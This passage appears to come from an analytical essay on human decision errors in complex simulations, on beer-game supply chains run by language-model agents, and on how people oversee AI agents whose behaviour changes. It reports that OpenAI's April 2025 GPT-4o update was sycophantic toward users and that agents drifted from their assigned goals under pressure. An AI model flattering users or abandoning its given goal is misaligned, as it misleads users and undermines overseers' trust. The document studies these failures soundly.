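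Dörner reports that neither intelligence nor previous education explained the difference, and that scientists did no better than people from the humanities. But comparing the best and worst players makes the contrast look sharper than it would across all the players. It also doesn't show whether jumping between topics caused a town's decline or resulted from it. A mayor whose town is failing has a new emergency in every session and may jump between topics for that reason. The players' similar questions at the start fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that poor players thought badly from the outset.

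### Twenty-four errors in three later microworlds

Dörner and Güss compiled a longer list of errors from three games. In MORO, players acted as development workers for 20 simulated years. In CHOCO FINE, they ran a Viennese chocolate company with more than 1,000 variables, and in WINFIRE, they fought forest fires for about 15 minutes. The players were 75 German and Austrian managers on training courses, 535 students from five countries who played WINFIRE, and 114 German and American students who played MORO.

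The two researchers identified the errors by watching people play and taking notes, an approach they compare to an ethnographer's. They chose one example of each error and explained why they considered it a mistake. They then sorted the errors by stage of problem solving, from noticing a problem to evaluating the result. They did not count how often each error occurred or compare managers with students, so the catalogue is evidence that people make these errors but not that the errors are common.

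Of the 24 examples, 15 come from CHOCO FINE, which only the managers played, so business experience did not prevent these errors. Most microworld research lacks such evidence from managers. However, the managers were new to this particular company, which is different from running a business they know.

One CHOCO FINE team had raised weak sales by stimulating demand. When sales of another product fell, the team did the same, although the company now had too few sales representatives. Dörner and Güss call this methodical rigidity, the use of a familiar procedure without checking whether the conditions still suit it. A MORO team paid for a campaign to change the Moros' diet and never looked at the result. The campaign had worked so well that the team could have sold more cattle. Dörner and Güss call this ballistic action because the player has no further influence after acting, like someone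 who has fired a cannon.

In a third example, a team sprayed against tsetse flies for a year, found that their number had gone from about 30,000 to 30,500, and stopped because it saw no effect. The spraying had in fact kept the flies from multiplying. After it stopped, their numbers rose, with catastrophic consequences for the cattle.

### Were these really errors?

In *Notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a commentary on Dörner's book, Scattered Thoughts objects that it is unclear how the large simulations determined the results of players' actions. The experimenters had a lot of room to influence which behavior succeeded, and they analyzed that behavior afterwards. Scattered Thoughts therefore treats the town and country games as exploratory and trusts the experiments with simple systems more.

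MORO supports the first part of this objection. Players had to invent their own measures, but the program could carry out only 25. When a player proposed developing tourism or asking the United Nations for money, the experimenter refused and gave a plausible reason. The player may have had a good idea that the programmers had not thought of.

Hindsight can also distort judgments about which decisions were mistakes. Dörner and Güss raise this problem with accident investigations, in which people know the outcome and look for a mistake that led to it. They argue that watching players during the game avoids the problem, but it does so only in part, because the observers knew how the simulation worked and saw what happened next. One CHOCO FINE team raised the price of its bitter chocolate because it was selling well. Sales then fell because, Dörner and Güss explain, the low price had been one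 of the main attractions. If sales had held up, the same decision could have seemed like good pricing. They concede that a behavior such as methodical rigidity is a mistake only in some situations.

A better test defines the errors first and then checks whether they predict failure. Güss, Tuason and Orduña (2015), in *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, did this with 103 students in the Philippines, who each played WINFIRE twice. Observers counted four errors:

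- dealing with one fire while others burned
- giving commands incorrectly or in the wrong order
- sending units to ground that had already burned
- sending distant units when closer ones were available

The researchers expected players who made more of these errors to save less forest. They report that strategies, tactics and errors together predicted success and failure, and that players made fewer errors with practice.

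This is a good reply to the charge that researchers can only recognize errors afterwards, but it covers only a small part of the catalogue of errors. Sending a fire engine to a field of ash is wasteful under any strategy, and giving commands in the wrong order has little to do with complexity. Only the first error closely resembles anything in Lohhausen. Güss and colleagues also declined to predict whether a sudden change of approach would help or hurt, since that depends on the change. The same caution applies to Lohhausen's mayors, some of whom may have had good reasons to switch topics. We can learn very little about side effects that take years to appear from a game in which 15 fires break out within 11 minutes.

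### Limited capacity and the wish to feel competent

To explain the players' errors, Dörner argued in 1983 that people can store a vast amount of knowledge but can take in and process very little new information at a time. Players running an unfamiliar town have a lot to take in. They also have many intentions at once, such as repairing the pool and finding apprenticeships, but can pursue only one at a time. In Dörner's model, each intention has a "selection pressure" that depends on its importance, its deadline and how likely the person thinks they are to succeed. The person acts on the intention with the highest pressure. If it goes badly, its pressure falls and another may replace it.

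When Dörner changed only the expected chance of success in this model, the behavior changed dramatically. With high confidence, the model worked through its intentions calmly. With low confidence, it jumped between them or burrowed into unimportant details. He also assumed that a sense of helplessness sets off emergency reactions, with a frequency that depends on this quantity:

1 − expected chance of success

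People in this state stop planning, take the first option that looks usable, and no longer revise their beliefs when something contradicts them. While they still have hope, they tend to become aggressive, and as hope fades, they flee or give up.

Some players avoided helplessness by comparing the system to something familiar. They might picture money in an economy as water flowing between tanks, or work out the stages of production in a refrigerator factory from the steps in rolling a cigarette. Such comparisons are never quite right, but they help players decide what to ask next. Dörner said that his program's behavior looked human, but left open whether it could predict what real people would do.

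By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to emotion and motivation. Dörner and Güss argue that these are the main causes of the 24 errors, and they trace 16 of the errors at least partly to the wish to feel competent. Failures and surprises weaken this feeling, and people restore it by doing something that feels effective, whether or not it solves the problem. Some groups spent the first 90 minutes of a three-hour game collecting information. On this account, the research felt like important work and put off the moment when they might fail.

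This explanation is plausible, but the same motive also has to explain why some players acted with no information. A theory that accounts for both too much planning and too little must predict which will occur. Dörner and Güss did not measure how competent their players felt, and limited capacity could also explain much of what they saw. They mention a later study by Hermida and Güss in which a brief lesson about such errors improved performance in WINFIRE and CHOCO FINE. That result is encouraging for training, but it fits both explanations.

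If the refund manager is overloaded, a shorter report should help her notice that a new rule is driving honest customers away, but if she is protecting her sense of competence, she may avoid that report because it is clear.

### Counterparts in the oversight of AI agents

Each error Dörner describes has a plausible counterpart in overseeing AI agents, but the evidence for most of them comes only from microworlds. Overseers may well make the errors marked "analogy" in the table; the existing interviews and experiments were not designed to look for them.

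| Error in the microworlds | Counterpart in overseeing AI agents | Observed in overseers? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving goals vague | Telling an agent to improve customer service without saying what may get worse in exchange | Analogy |
| Repairing whatever is most visible | Restricting the agent that paid a false claim when another agent had wrongly cleared it | Partly. Players in Parakh and Feigh's naval game seemed to blame the wrong adviser, but they were not supervising agents |
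| Ignoring side effects | Judging a stricter fraud rule only by the amount of fraud | Analogy. He and colleagues did not measure whether managers overlooked the decline in human review |
| Not checking the effects of earlier decisions | Assuming that an agent did what its plan described | Yes, in developers' own accounts to Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| Jumping between topics or burrowing into one | Studying one agent's log while the others run unwatched | Analogy |
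| Using ever stronger measures | Tightening an agent's limits again before the last change has had time to work | Analogy |
| Repeating a routine when conditions have changed | Approving a dangerous command like the harmless ones before it | Yes, among Anthropic's paid testers, although fatigue or indifference may be the reason |
| Blaming others | Blaming the model's supplier for a fault in one's own instructions | Analogy |

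The two clearest matches concern how people check an agent's work, and neither involves a side effect spreading through an operation. A researcher looking for errors involving side effects would have to record both what a manager expected each change to do and what the change did.

Anthropic's engineers made a mistake similar to the tsetse one, though with better reason, when they removed the workaround for the compiler error in August 2025. In both cases the people in charge stopped a protective measure that was still working, and only then learned how much harm it had been preventing.

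## Chains of interacting agents and the beer distribution game

The mayors of Lohhausen made every decision in their town, whereas each person in a supply chain controls one link and sees little of the others. Together, these people can produce swings in orders that none of them wants. The growth of these swings from the customer's end of the chain to the factory's is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers have studied it for decades with the beer distribution game, a microworld from MIT, and some have recently given all its roles to language models.

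### Four roles and one change in demand

A team consists of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player receives a delivery, ships beer to the next player toward the customer, and decides how much to order from their own supplier (the factory decides how much to brew). Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive after an order, or three for the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but can't ship costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

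Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analyzed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives of a computer company. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5, when they began buying eight, and nothing else changed. On average, orders peaked at 15 cases a week for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. Most players ran out of beer and later had far too much. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 they would have incurred using a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Sterman had dropped 37 other games because of bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in games with the largest swings, so the true average cost was probably somewhat higher.

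### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players order roughly like this:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × orders on the way), or zero if the result is negative

- Expected demand is what the player thinks the next link will order, estimated from its recent orders.
- Stock is the number of cases on hand minus the number owed.
- Orders on the way are cases that the player has ordered but not yet received.
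- The target is the level the player wants for stock plus the counted part of the orders on the way.
- α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week.
- β is the share of the orders on the way that the player takes into account. At 1 the player counts every case, and at 0 an order has no influence until it arrives.

Sterman fitted the rule to each player's decisions, and it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in their orders. The average α was 0.26 and the average β was 0.34, so the typical player counted only about a third of the beer on its way. Only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds. Costs were lowest when α and β were both 1.

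A small example shows why β matters. Two shops each sell four cases a week, keep 12 in stock and receive every order three weeks later. In week 1, sales rise to eight a week, and both owners correctly expect them to stay there. Both try to make up the whole shortfall at once (α = 1). The first owner ignores orders on the way and has a target of 12 cases. The second counts all of them and has a target of 28, which is 12 in stock plus two deliveries of eight on the way.

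| Week | First shop: stock | First shop: order | Second shop: stock | Second shop: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

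In week 1 the second owner orders eight cases to replace the week's sales, four to refill the stock, and eight more because the next two deliveries will each be four cases short. After that, eight a week is enough. The first owner orders less in week 1 but then keeps reordering the same missing beer. He ends up with 32 cases, stops ordering for four weeks, runs out in week 12 and starts again. His supplier gets an order for 20 cases in week 3 and none in week 6, although customers buy eight every week.

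Some amplification is reasonable. Even the second owner passes on a bigger jump than the customers made, because a lasting rise in sales justifies one large order. The first owner is also more extreme than most of Sterman's players, who corrected about a quarter of the shortfall each week. The player who ran the factory for a team named Grizzly came close, ignoring all orders on the way and trying to make up 65% of the shortfall every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50. On another team, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory's player counted everything on the way and passed on a slightly smaller swing than they received.

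### Swings when everyone knows the demand

Nobody had told Sterman's players how demand would behave, so they could reasonably blame uncertainty for the swings in their orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told 44 business undergraduates that customers would buy between zero and eight cases every week, with each number equally likely, and kept this information on a board throughout the game. In theory, each player should then pass on the orders they receive, and the swings should not grow. Yet the swings grew in 27 of the 33 steps from one link to the next. All 44 players gave less weight to beer already on the way than to beer in stock.

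A second group of 44 played the same game but could see a bar chart of the stock at every link. The table gives the average variance of orders, which measures how widely they swing.

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks hidden | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Stocks shown | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |

The chart mainly helped the distributors and factories, the players furthest from the customer. Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players still made the underlying error of giving too little weight to orders on the way. Croson and Donohue suggest that the upstream players used the chart to anticipate what their own customers would order.

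This benefit is less certain than the bullwhip effect itself. Croson and Donohue report p = 0.028 for the overall reduction, but that value is one-sided, and the two-sided test they describe would give about 0.055. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a later replication at two universities, which found a significant reduction at one (p = 0.048) but not at the other (p = 0.221).

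Croson and Donohue also ran the game without shared stock data with members of a logistics managers' association. They excluded one team that had colluded and still done worst, which left 16 people in four teams. Fifteen underweighted orders they had placed but not yet received, and the swings grew in 75% of the steps, though less steeply than among the students. Many of these managers already knew the game, so their milder swings may reflect familiarity with it rather than professional skill. Professional experience evidently doesn't remove the error, but four teams are too few to show how much it helps.

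### Language models in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a language model makes each player's weekly decision from that player's own information. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B, which is very small. None of these is a frontier model, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would play. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with the rise in demand that Sterman used. The human benchmark was more than 100 Georgia Tech students from 12 cohorts.

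| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Without any adjustments, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the student teams' and Qwen's was 77% below. With better instructions, shared data and a spending limit, the best setup's cost was 80% below. These percentages are somewhat inconsistent, since the first implies that students averaged about 5,900 and the second about 6,900, but the advantage is large either way. Older models did much worse. Some had costs about twice the students', and two broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

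Long and colleagues defend the comparison with students by citing research in which managers did about equally well, but in one of the papers they cite, by Croson and Donohue, a small group of managers had milder swings than the students. A more serious problem is that students are easy to beat. Sterman's simple rule, with the right settings, produced costs 90% lower than those of his human players. He chose those settings knowing the demand pattern, and his games ran longer, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but beating people at this game still doesn't require much intelligence.

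### Differences between identical runs

The 30 runs were identical in demand, instructions and starting stocks, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its orders can differ each time. Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences agent bullwhip. If Var is the variance of orders across the runs in a given week, it occurs when either of these ratios exceeds 1:

Var(orders of this link) ÷ Var(orders of the link nearer the customer), in the same week

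Var(orders next week) ÷ Var(orders this week), at the same link

Agent bullwhip is variation between runs that grows from retailer to factory, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect is about how orders rise and fall over time in a single run. For example, if the retailer orders 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three runs while the factory brews 0, 8 and 40, there is agent bullwhip even if the orders within each run barely change from week to week.

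With Qwen-3 4B, retailers' orders hardly differed between runs, but distributors' and factories' orders differed widely, and the differences grew as the game went on. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

Majority voting is a common way to reduce randomness in a model's answers. Long and colleagues had the model answer each ordering question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the runs still differed widely and still contained extreme orders. They argue that the model lacks a sound ordering policy, for instance because it overreacts to backlogs, so more answers repeat the same bad reasoning. This explains the high costs better than it explains the differences between runs, because a model that made the same mistake every time would produce identical runs.

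Their second explanation is that voting reduces randomness without eliminating it, and a poor policy amplifies what remains. In the two-shop example, suppose each owner accidentally orders one extra case in week 1. The second owner orders one case less in week 2, and the mistake has disappeared by week 5. In the first shop, the mistake still affects the order in week 12. If this explanation is right, an unreliable chain may need a better policy more than more careful individual decisions.

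### Spending limits and training

Long and colleagues also tried a fixed limit on how much each agent could spend. It lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. They report savings for Qwen of 3% in one place and 22% in another. In the second comparison, the limit also cut the variation between Qwen's runs from 26% to 12% and the highest cost by 45%.

This is a large gain from a rule that people can apply without understanding the chain. But in that test the limit was twice total customer demand, which the experimenters knew in advance. A company that doesn't know future demand could set the limit so high that it doesn't prevent panic buying, or so low that its agents can't respond when demand really does triple.

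Training worked even better. Long and colleagues let Qwen play many simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions did. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the variation between runs fell to 13%, and the most expensive run cost 1,353. They trained one shared model for all four roles, though each agent still saw only its own link when it played. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

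The paper presents this as a lesson about training on the costs of the whole chain. However, the most successful version of the shared training also judged each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it. The contrast therefore suggests that learning from experience in all four roles was important, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agents need a common goal.

### A better agent in one link

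Companies often upgrade one part of an operation at a time. Jiang and colleagues tested this by mixing agents with weaker and stronger reasoning in the version of the game where everyone knows the range of demand. The weaker agents were DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, and the stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. Each chain had four weaker agents, four stronger ones, or three weaker and one stronger, and each arrangement played the game 32 times.

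The bullwhip effect appeared in every arrangement, and the models, like people, underweighted orders they had placed but not yet received. When a stronger agent replaced the wholesaler, distributor or factory and the agents couldn't see one another's stocks, that agent's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. A stronger retailer brought moderate gains. Four stronger agents with shared information had the lowest total cost.

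Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were self-interested, but the agents may simply have been pursuing the aim the game gave them, which was for each to minimize its own cost. Either way, the practical problem is that a manager who upgrades the distributor's agent and checks only the distributor's costs would see an improvement and might upgrade the agents at other links as a result.

The two groups disagree about which information to share. Jiang and colleagues found that showing agents the stocks and backlogs of other links reduced the swings in every arrangement. Long and colleagues found that current customer demand helped every model they tested, but that data on stocks and orders on the way helped little and often made the swings worse. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

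Language models also resemble people less closely than the shared errors suggest. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had models take part in nine published experiments on business decisions, including Croson and Donohue's. The models, which were older and had no special reasoning abilities, usually reproduced the direction of an effect but often not the spread of people's answers. In the human data that Jiang and colleagues quote, some enormous outliers raised the average order variance in one group to 8,434, although the median was about 20. The average for comparable DeepSeek-V3 agents was 39. Chains of language models may therefore be a poor guide to how often people fail badly.

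### Agents that go wrong together

Errors can also add up when agents work side by side. If ten traders misjudge a share price independently, some will buy too much and others too little, so much of the error will cancel out. But if they all misjudge it in the same direction, adding more traders won't help.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) presented seven language models with 64 market situations and recorded how each would trade. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value, then compared the remainder across models. The remainder includes reactions to recent trends and analysts' opinions and isn't always a mistake, so the study measures shared tendencies rather than errors.

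More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, and it made no detectable difference whether both models came from the same company. If the correlation between models is ρ and the variance of one model's remainder is σ², the variance of the average of N models is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In these data, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging any number of such models could remove only about half of the variance. The link with capability is suggestive but uncertain, because the 21 pairs all came from the same seven models and so are not independent.

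In a separate simulation, Ross and colleagues filled a market with copies of one model and traders who bought and sold at random. More AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the increase came from obedience rather than poor judgment. But nobody would have predicted the increase from the agents' good performance with accurate information.

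### The view from one link

None of these experiments had a person oversee the agents, but the beer game shows how misleading it can be to see only one link in the chain. After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a large wave that peaked at 12 to 40 cases and then collapsed. Actual demand had risen once, to eight cases, and stayed there. Players running the factories and distributors, who were furthest from the customer, tended to draw the largest waves. Many players then argued that better forecasts of customer demand would have helped, although their own ordering had caused most of the trouble.

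An overseer who reads only one agent's log would be in much the same position. Suppose an AI agent supplies the first shop in the earlier example. Its log would show orders climbing to 20 cases and then stopping for four weeks. If the agent then cut production, the overseer would probably approve, because customers would seem to have lost interest. The log would contain no obvious error because the cause lies in another link of the chain.

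To notice the problem, the overseer would need to see customer sales next to the orders at every link. If sales are steady and the factory's orders swing, the chain itself is producing the swings. A count of orders on the way would also help, because people and models tend to neglect it. If different companies own the links, they may refuse to share these figures, but Croson and Donohue's results suggest that information from the customer's end is the most useful to ask for.

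Even a company that could see the whole chain would not detect agent bullwhip, because it observes only one run. Its records can't show whether a stable year reflects a reliable system or luck. To find out, the company would have to simulate the same year many times and compare the results.

This applies most directly to agents that pass on quantities and wait for results, for example when they order goods, hire temporary staff or reserve computing power. Agents that pass on text, for example when one drafts a report for another to check, can also spread errors. But their chain has no stock or outstanding orders, so the beer game is only an analogy for it.

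### Agents that beat people on average

If agents run a supply chain at a fifth of the students' cost, it makes little sense, at least in this game, to have an ordinary manager approve every order. Qwen's most expensive run cost less than half of what the average student team spent. People also tend to neglect orders that are already on the way, so a manager who overruled the agent during a shortage could easily make things worse.

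The case for having people watch for the rare runs that go badly wrong is stronger for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, whose worst runs cost more than the average student team's. But people have bad runs too, as the outliers in the human data show, and the spending limit made Qwen's worst run much cheaper without anyone watching. People are most useful where a fixed limit can't distinguish a real emergency from a panic. If orders suddenly triple, someone has to find out whether customers want three times as much beer or the agents are reacting to one another, and decide whether to raise the limit.

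Researchers also know least about the rare failures. If one run in ten ended in disaster, 30 runs would still have about a 4% chance of including none, and they would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. Repeating the same game more often wouldn't expose a failure like the one in the simulated market, because the agents there performed well until they all received the same false information.

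## Systems whose dynamics change while they are being supervised

Costs and delivery times in the beer game stay the same throughout, so what a player learns about the supply chain remains true. The rules of a nonstationary system change over time, so an overseer who knows the system well can still be wrong because her knowledge describes how it used to work.

### Three sources of change

The refund operation can change because its environment changes, because the supplier replaces the model, or because the agent adapts. The agent can adapt to its own past cases, which it treats as precedents, or to its overseer. If the manager reverses large payments but never reviews small ones, an agent that learns from her corrections may become strict above a certain sum and lenient below it.

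Each source calls for a different remedy: better checks for new fraud, a return to the old model for a bad update, and clearing the agent's notes for a bad set of precedents. But all three could raise the weekly total by the same amount. Osman et al. consider uncertainty about the source of a change a major reason why nonstationary environments are hard to manage, and add that infrequent feedback makes it worse. The manager can narrow the possibilities by giving the agent the same old claims twice, once with its notes and once without. If the verdicts differ more than they do between two identical runs, the notes are affecting them.

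### How fast to revise an estimate

Suppose the manager keeps a running estimate of the average refund and corrects it every week:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest figure − old estimate)

This is exponential smoothing. After a sudden, lasting change, the share of it that her estimate has still not absorbed after n weeks is (1 − learning rate)ⁿ. A high learning rate absorbs the change sooner, but it also lets more of each week's chance variation into the estimate. If the weekly figures vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 euro, the standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of this quantity:

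learning rate ÷ (2 − learning rate)

| Learning rate | Weeks to absorb 90% of a sudden change | Standard deviation of the estimate when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.23 euros |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.33 euros |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.58 euros |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 euro |

If a new model raises the average refund from 28 to 31 euros, a manager with a learning rate of 0.1 will estimate the average at about 29 euros after four weeks. A manager with a rate of 0.5 will estimate it at 30.80 euros, but in months when the average is steady, random variation will move her estimate two and a half times as far as the first manager's.

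A supervisor's best learning rate, meaning how far she revises her estimate after each new observation, is higher when the system changes often and lower when the data are noisy. Ideally she would raise it after an update and lower it once the system had settled. To do this, she has to consider the system that produced the data as well as the data, which people seem to do badly.

### Red balls, blue balls and a hidden switch

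Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had a computer draw balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. The urns could be similar (60% red against 40% red) or very different (90% against 10%). Participants saw all these numbers throughout, so they had the information needed to calculate the probability that the switch had happened.

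After a blue ball, the correct odds of a switch are:

[p + (1 − p) × q] ÷ [(1 − p) × (1 − q)] × d

Here p is the probability that a switch had already happened before this draw, q is the chance of a switch at each draw, and d is how many times more likely a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. Depending on q and d, a blue ball can be almost worthless or fairly convincing as evidence of a switch. If the first ball is blue, the probability of a switch is only 3% when the system is stable and the urns are similar (q = 0.02, d = 1.5), but 69% when the system is unstable and the urns are very different (q = 0.2, d = 9).

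In the first experiment, 40 people each saw 18 sequences of ten balls and estimated the probability after every ball. In the most unstable system with the clearest signals, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but their estimate rose by only 12. In the most stable system with the noisiest signals, it should have risen by about 6 points but rose by only 2. Participants reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall was greatest where change was likely and the evidence was clear.

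A second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, used sequences that led to nearly the same correct answer in different systems. Participants tended to overestimate the chance of a switch in stable, noisy systems and to underestimate it in unstable systems with clear signals. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. Because the correct answers were nearly the same, the pattern is hard to dismiss as random error.

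In the third experiment, 50 students earned 9 cents each time they correctly predicted the color of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they first did so when the chance of a switch was only 11% in the most stable and noisy system, and 90% in the most unstable and precise one. The 90% figure exaggerates their slowness, because a single blue ball in that system raises the chance that the next draw comes from the blue urn from 20% to 75%, so even an ideal player would start at 75% or more. No similar jump explains the overreaction in the noisy system, although some of those early predictions may have been guesses.

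The students who predicted colors changed their minds 42% more often than an ideal player, while the people who estimated probabilities were too cautious, so these results don't show that people generally react too little or too much. The difference between systems, however, recurred across the results. Practice helped only a little. In the first experiment, participants improved early in the session and then stopped improving, even though they learned after every sequence whether and when the switch had occurred.

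By analogy, the refund manager may overreact to one strange payment and rewrite the rules of an agent that nobody has changed for months. If the agent fails several test claims the day after an update, she may do too little, even though a real change is now likely and the evidence is good. Her task is also harder than the participants' because she isn't shown the chance of a change.

### Learning that the controls have changed

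People can adapt very quickly when a system responds immediately. In *Adaptive Dynamic Response Characteristics of the Human Operator in Simple Manual Control*, Young, Green and colleagues (1964) had people use a control to keep a moving signal on target, then suddenly changed the system's gain (how strongly it responds to a movement of the control) or polarity (the direction of the response). After a polarity reversal, pushing right moves the signal left.

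In *The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes*, Miller and Elkind (1967) proposed that a trained controller detects a sudden change in a system's dynamics by comparing what they observe with what they expected, then identifies the change and adapts to it. This generally takes between two and five seconds. At first, people keep controlling the system as they did before the change. After a polarity reversal, this means that every correction makes the error larger, so the change is hard to overlook.

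Experience clearly helps in this task, because only someone who knows how the signal should move can notice when it moves differently. But the controller makes many small movements and sees the result of each immediately, whereas the refund manager changes a rule perhaps once a month and then waits three weeks for the first parcels to be opened. If her new rule fails, she has to decide whether the agent has changed or the rule was bad from the start.

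### Practiced strategies that no longer fit

Experience can also commit people to one way of working. Cañas, Antolí and colleagues (2005), in *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies*, studied this with FireChief, a microworld in which participants fight a spreading fire with trucks and helicopters. De Obeso Orendain and Wood, in *Cognitive Modeling of Strategies in Dynamic Tasks*, analyzed records from the study's 72 participants. Some had played an identical scenario 16 times, with a strong wind always driving the fire east. They increasingly chose the strategy that worked best, clearing a strip of land to stop the fire from spreading. They used it in about 65% of trials and scored an average of 82 with it, compared with 58 for those who dropped water here and there as the fire moved.

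Cañas and colleagues found that an unexpected change made people perform worse only if it was relevant to the strategy they were using. A change of wind, for example, should be a bigger problem for someone whose firebreak lies to the east than for someone who drops water on whatever is burning. The type of training also affected how flexible people were, so repeating one scenario is different from practising many, even for the same number of hours.

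De Obeso Orendain and Wood built a computer model of the players that may explain why habits persist. Each successful command raises the value of the rules that produced it, and the model uses the rules with the highest value. After many successes, a strategy has such a large lead over its rivals that it may have to fail several times before the model abandons it. The model's scores improved over the 16 trials much as people's did, but it was designed to fit these players, so the resemblance is only modest evidence that people learn this way.

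### A better model and a worse team

An overseer forms habits about when to trust the AI. Suppose the refund agent gets 80 of every 100 claims right, and all 20 of its mistakes concern electronics. The manager has learned this, so she decides the electronics claims herself and gets them right, and together they make no mistakes. The supplier then releases a better model, which gets 85 claims right, including all the electronics, but makes 15 mistakes with clothing. If she keeps deciding only the electronics claims, the team's score falls from 100 to 85 even though the agent has improved.

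In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI whose mistakes followed a pattern they could learn. An update that made the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse if it introduced mistakes where people had come to trust the AI. The researchers measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right, which is 65 out of 80, or 81%, in the refund example. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and that developers could improve compatibility by penalizing new mistakes during training.

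Those participants received advice on one decision at a time, so the experiment is closer to answering permission requests than to overseeing an agent that works alone. Updates can introduce new errors in language models too, as they did in the simple classifiers of 2019. *MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, reported a method that reduced these errors by up to 40% when one Llama model was replaced with its successor. But how well people oversee an updated model also depends on whether they find out where the new errors are.

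### An update that users liked in testing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, explains what went wrong.

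The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results. It released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

A blind spot shared by OpenAI's measurements explains this better than underreaction at a time when change was likely. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Testing whether users liked the model could not reveal that it was too agreeable. OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened another one that had been holding sycophancy in check. Hindsight also makes the testers' vague unease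 seem more informative than it was. To judge its value, OpenAI would need to know how often testers feel the same way about updates that turn out to be harmless.

OpenAI reversed this update much faster than Anthropic's engineers found the faults that degraded Claude's answers later that year. Users could recognize excessive praise in a single reply, and the cause was a recent, known release. Sycophancy would be harder to notice in the refund agent, which might agree with the manager that her new fraud rule was working.

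### Agents that drift from their goals

An agent's behavior can also change during a long run without any update, because everything it has done becomes part of the text it responds to. In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock market and then pressuring them toward a competing one. All the models drifted to some extent. In the hardest setting, the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text.

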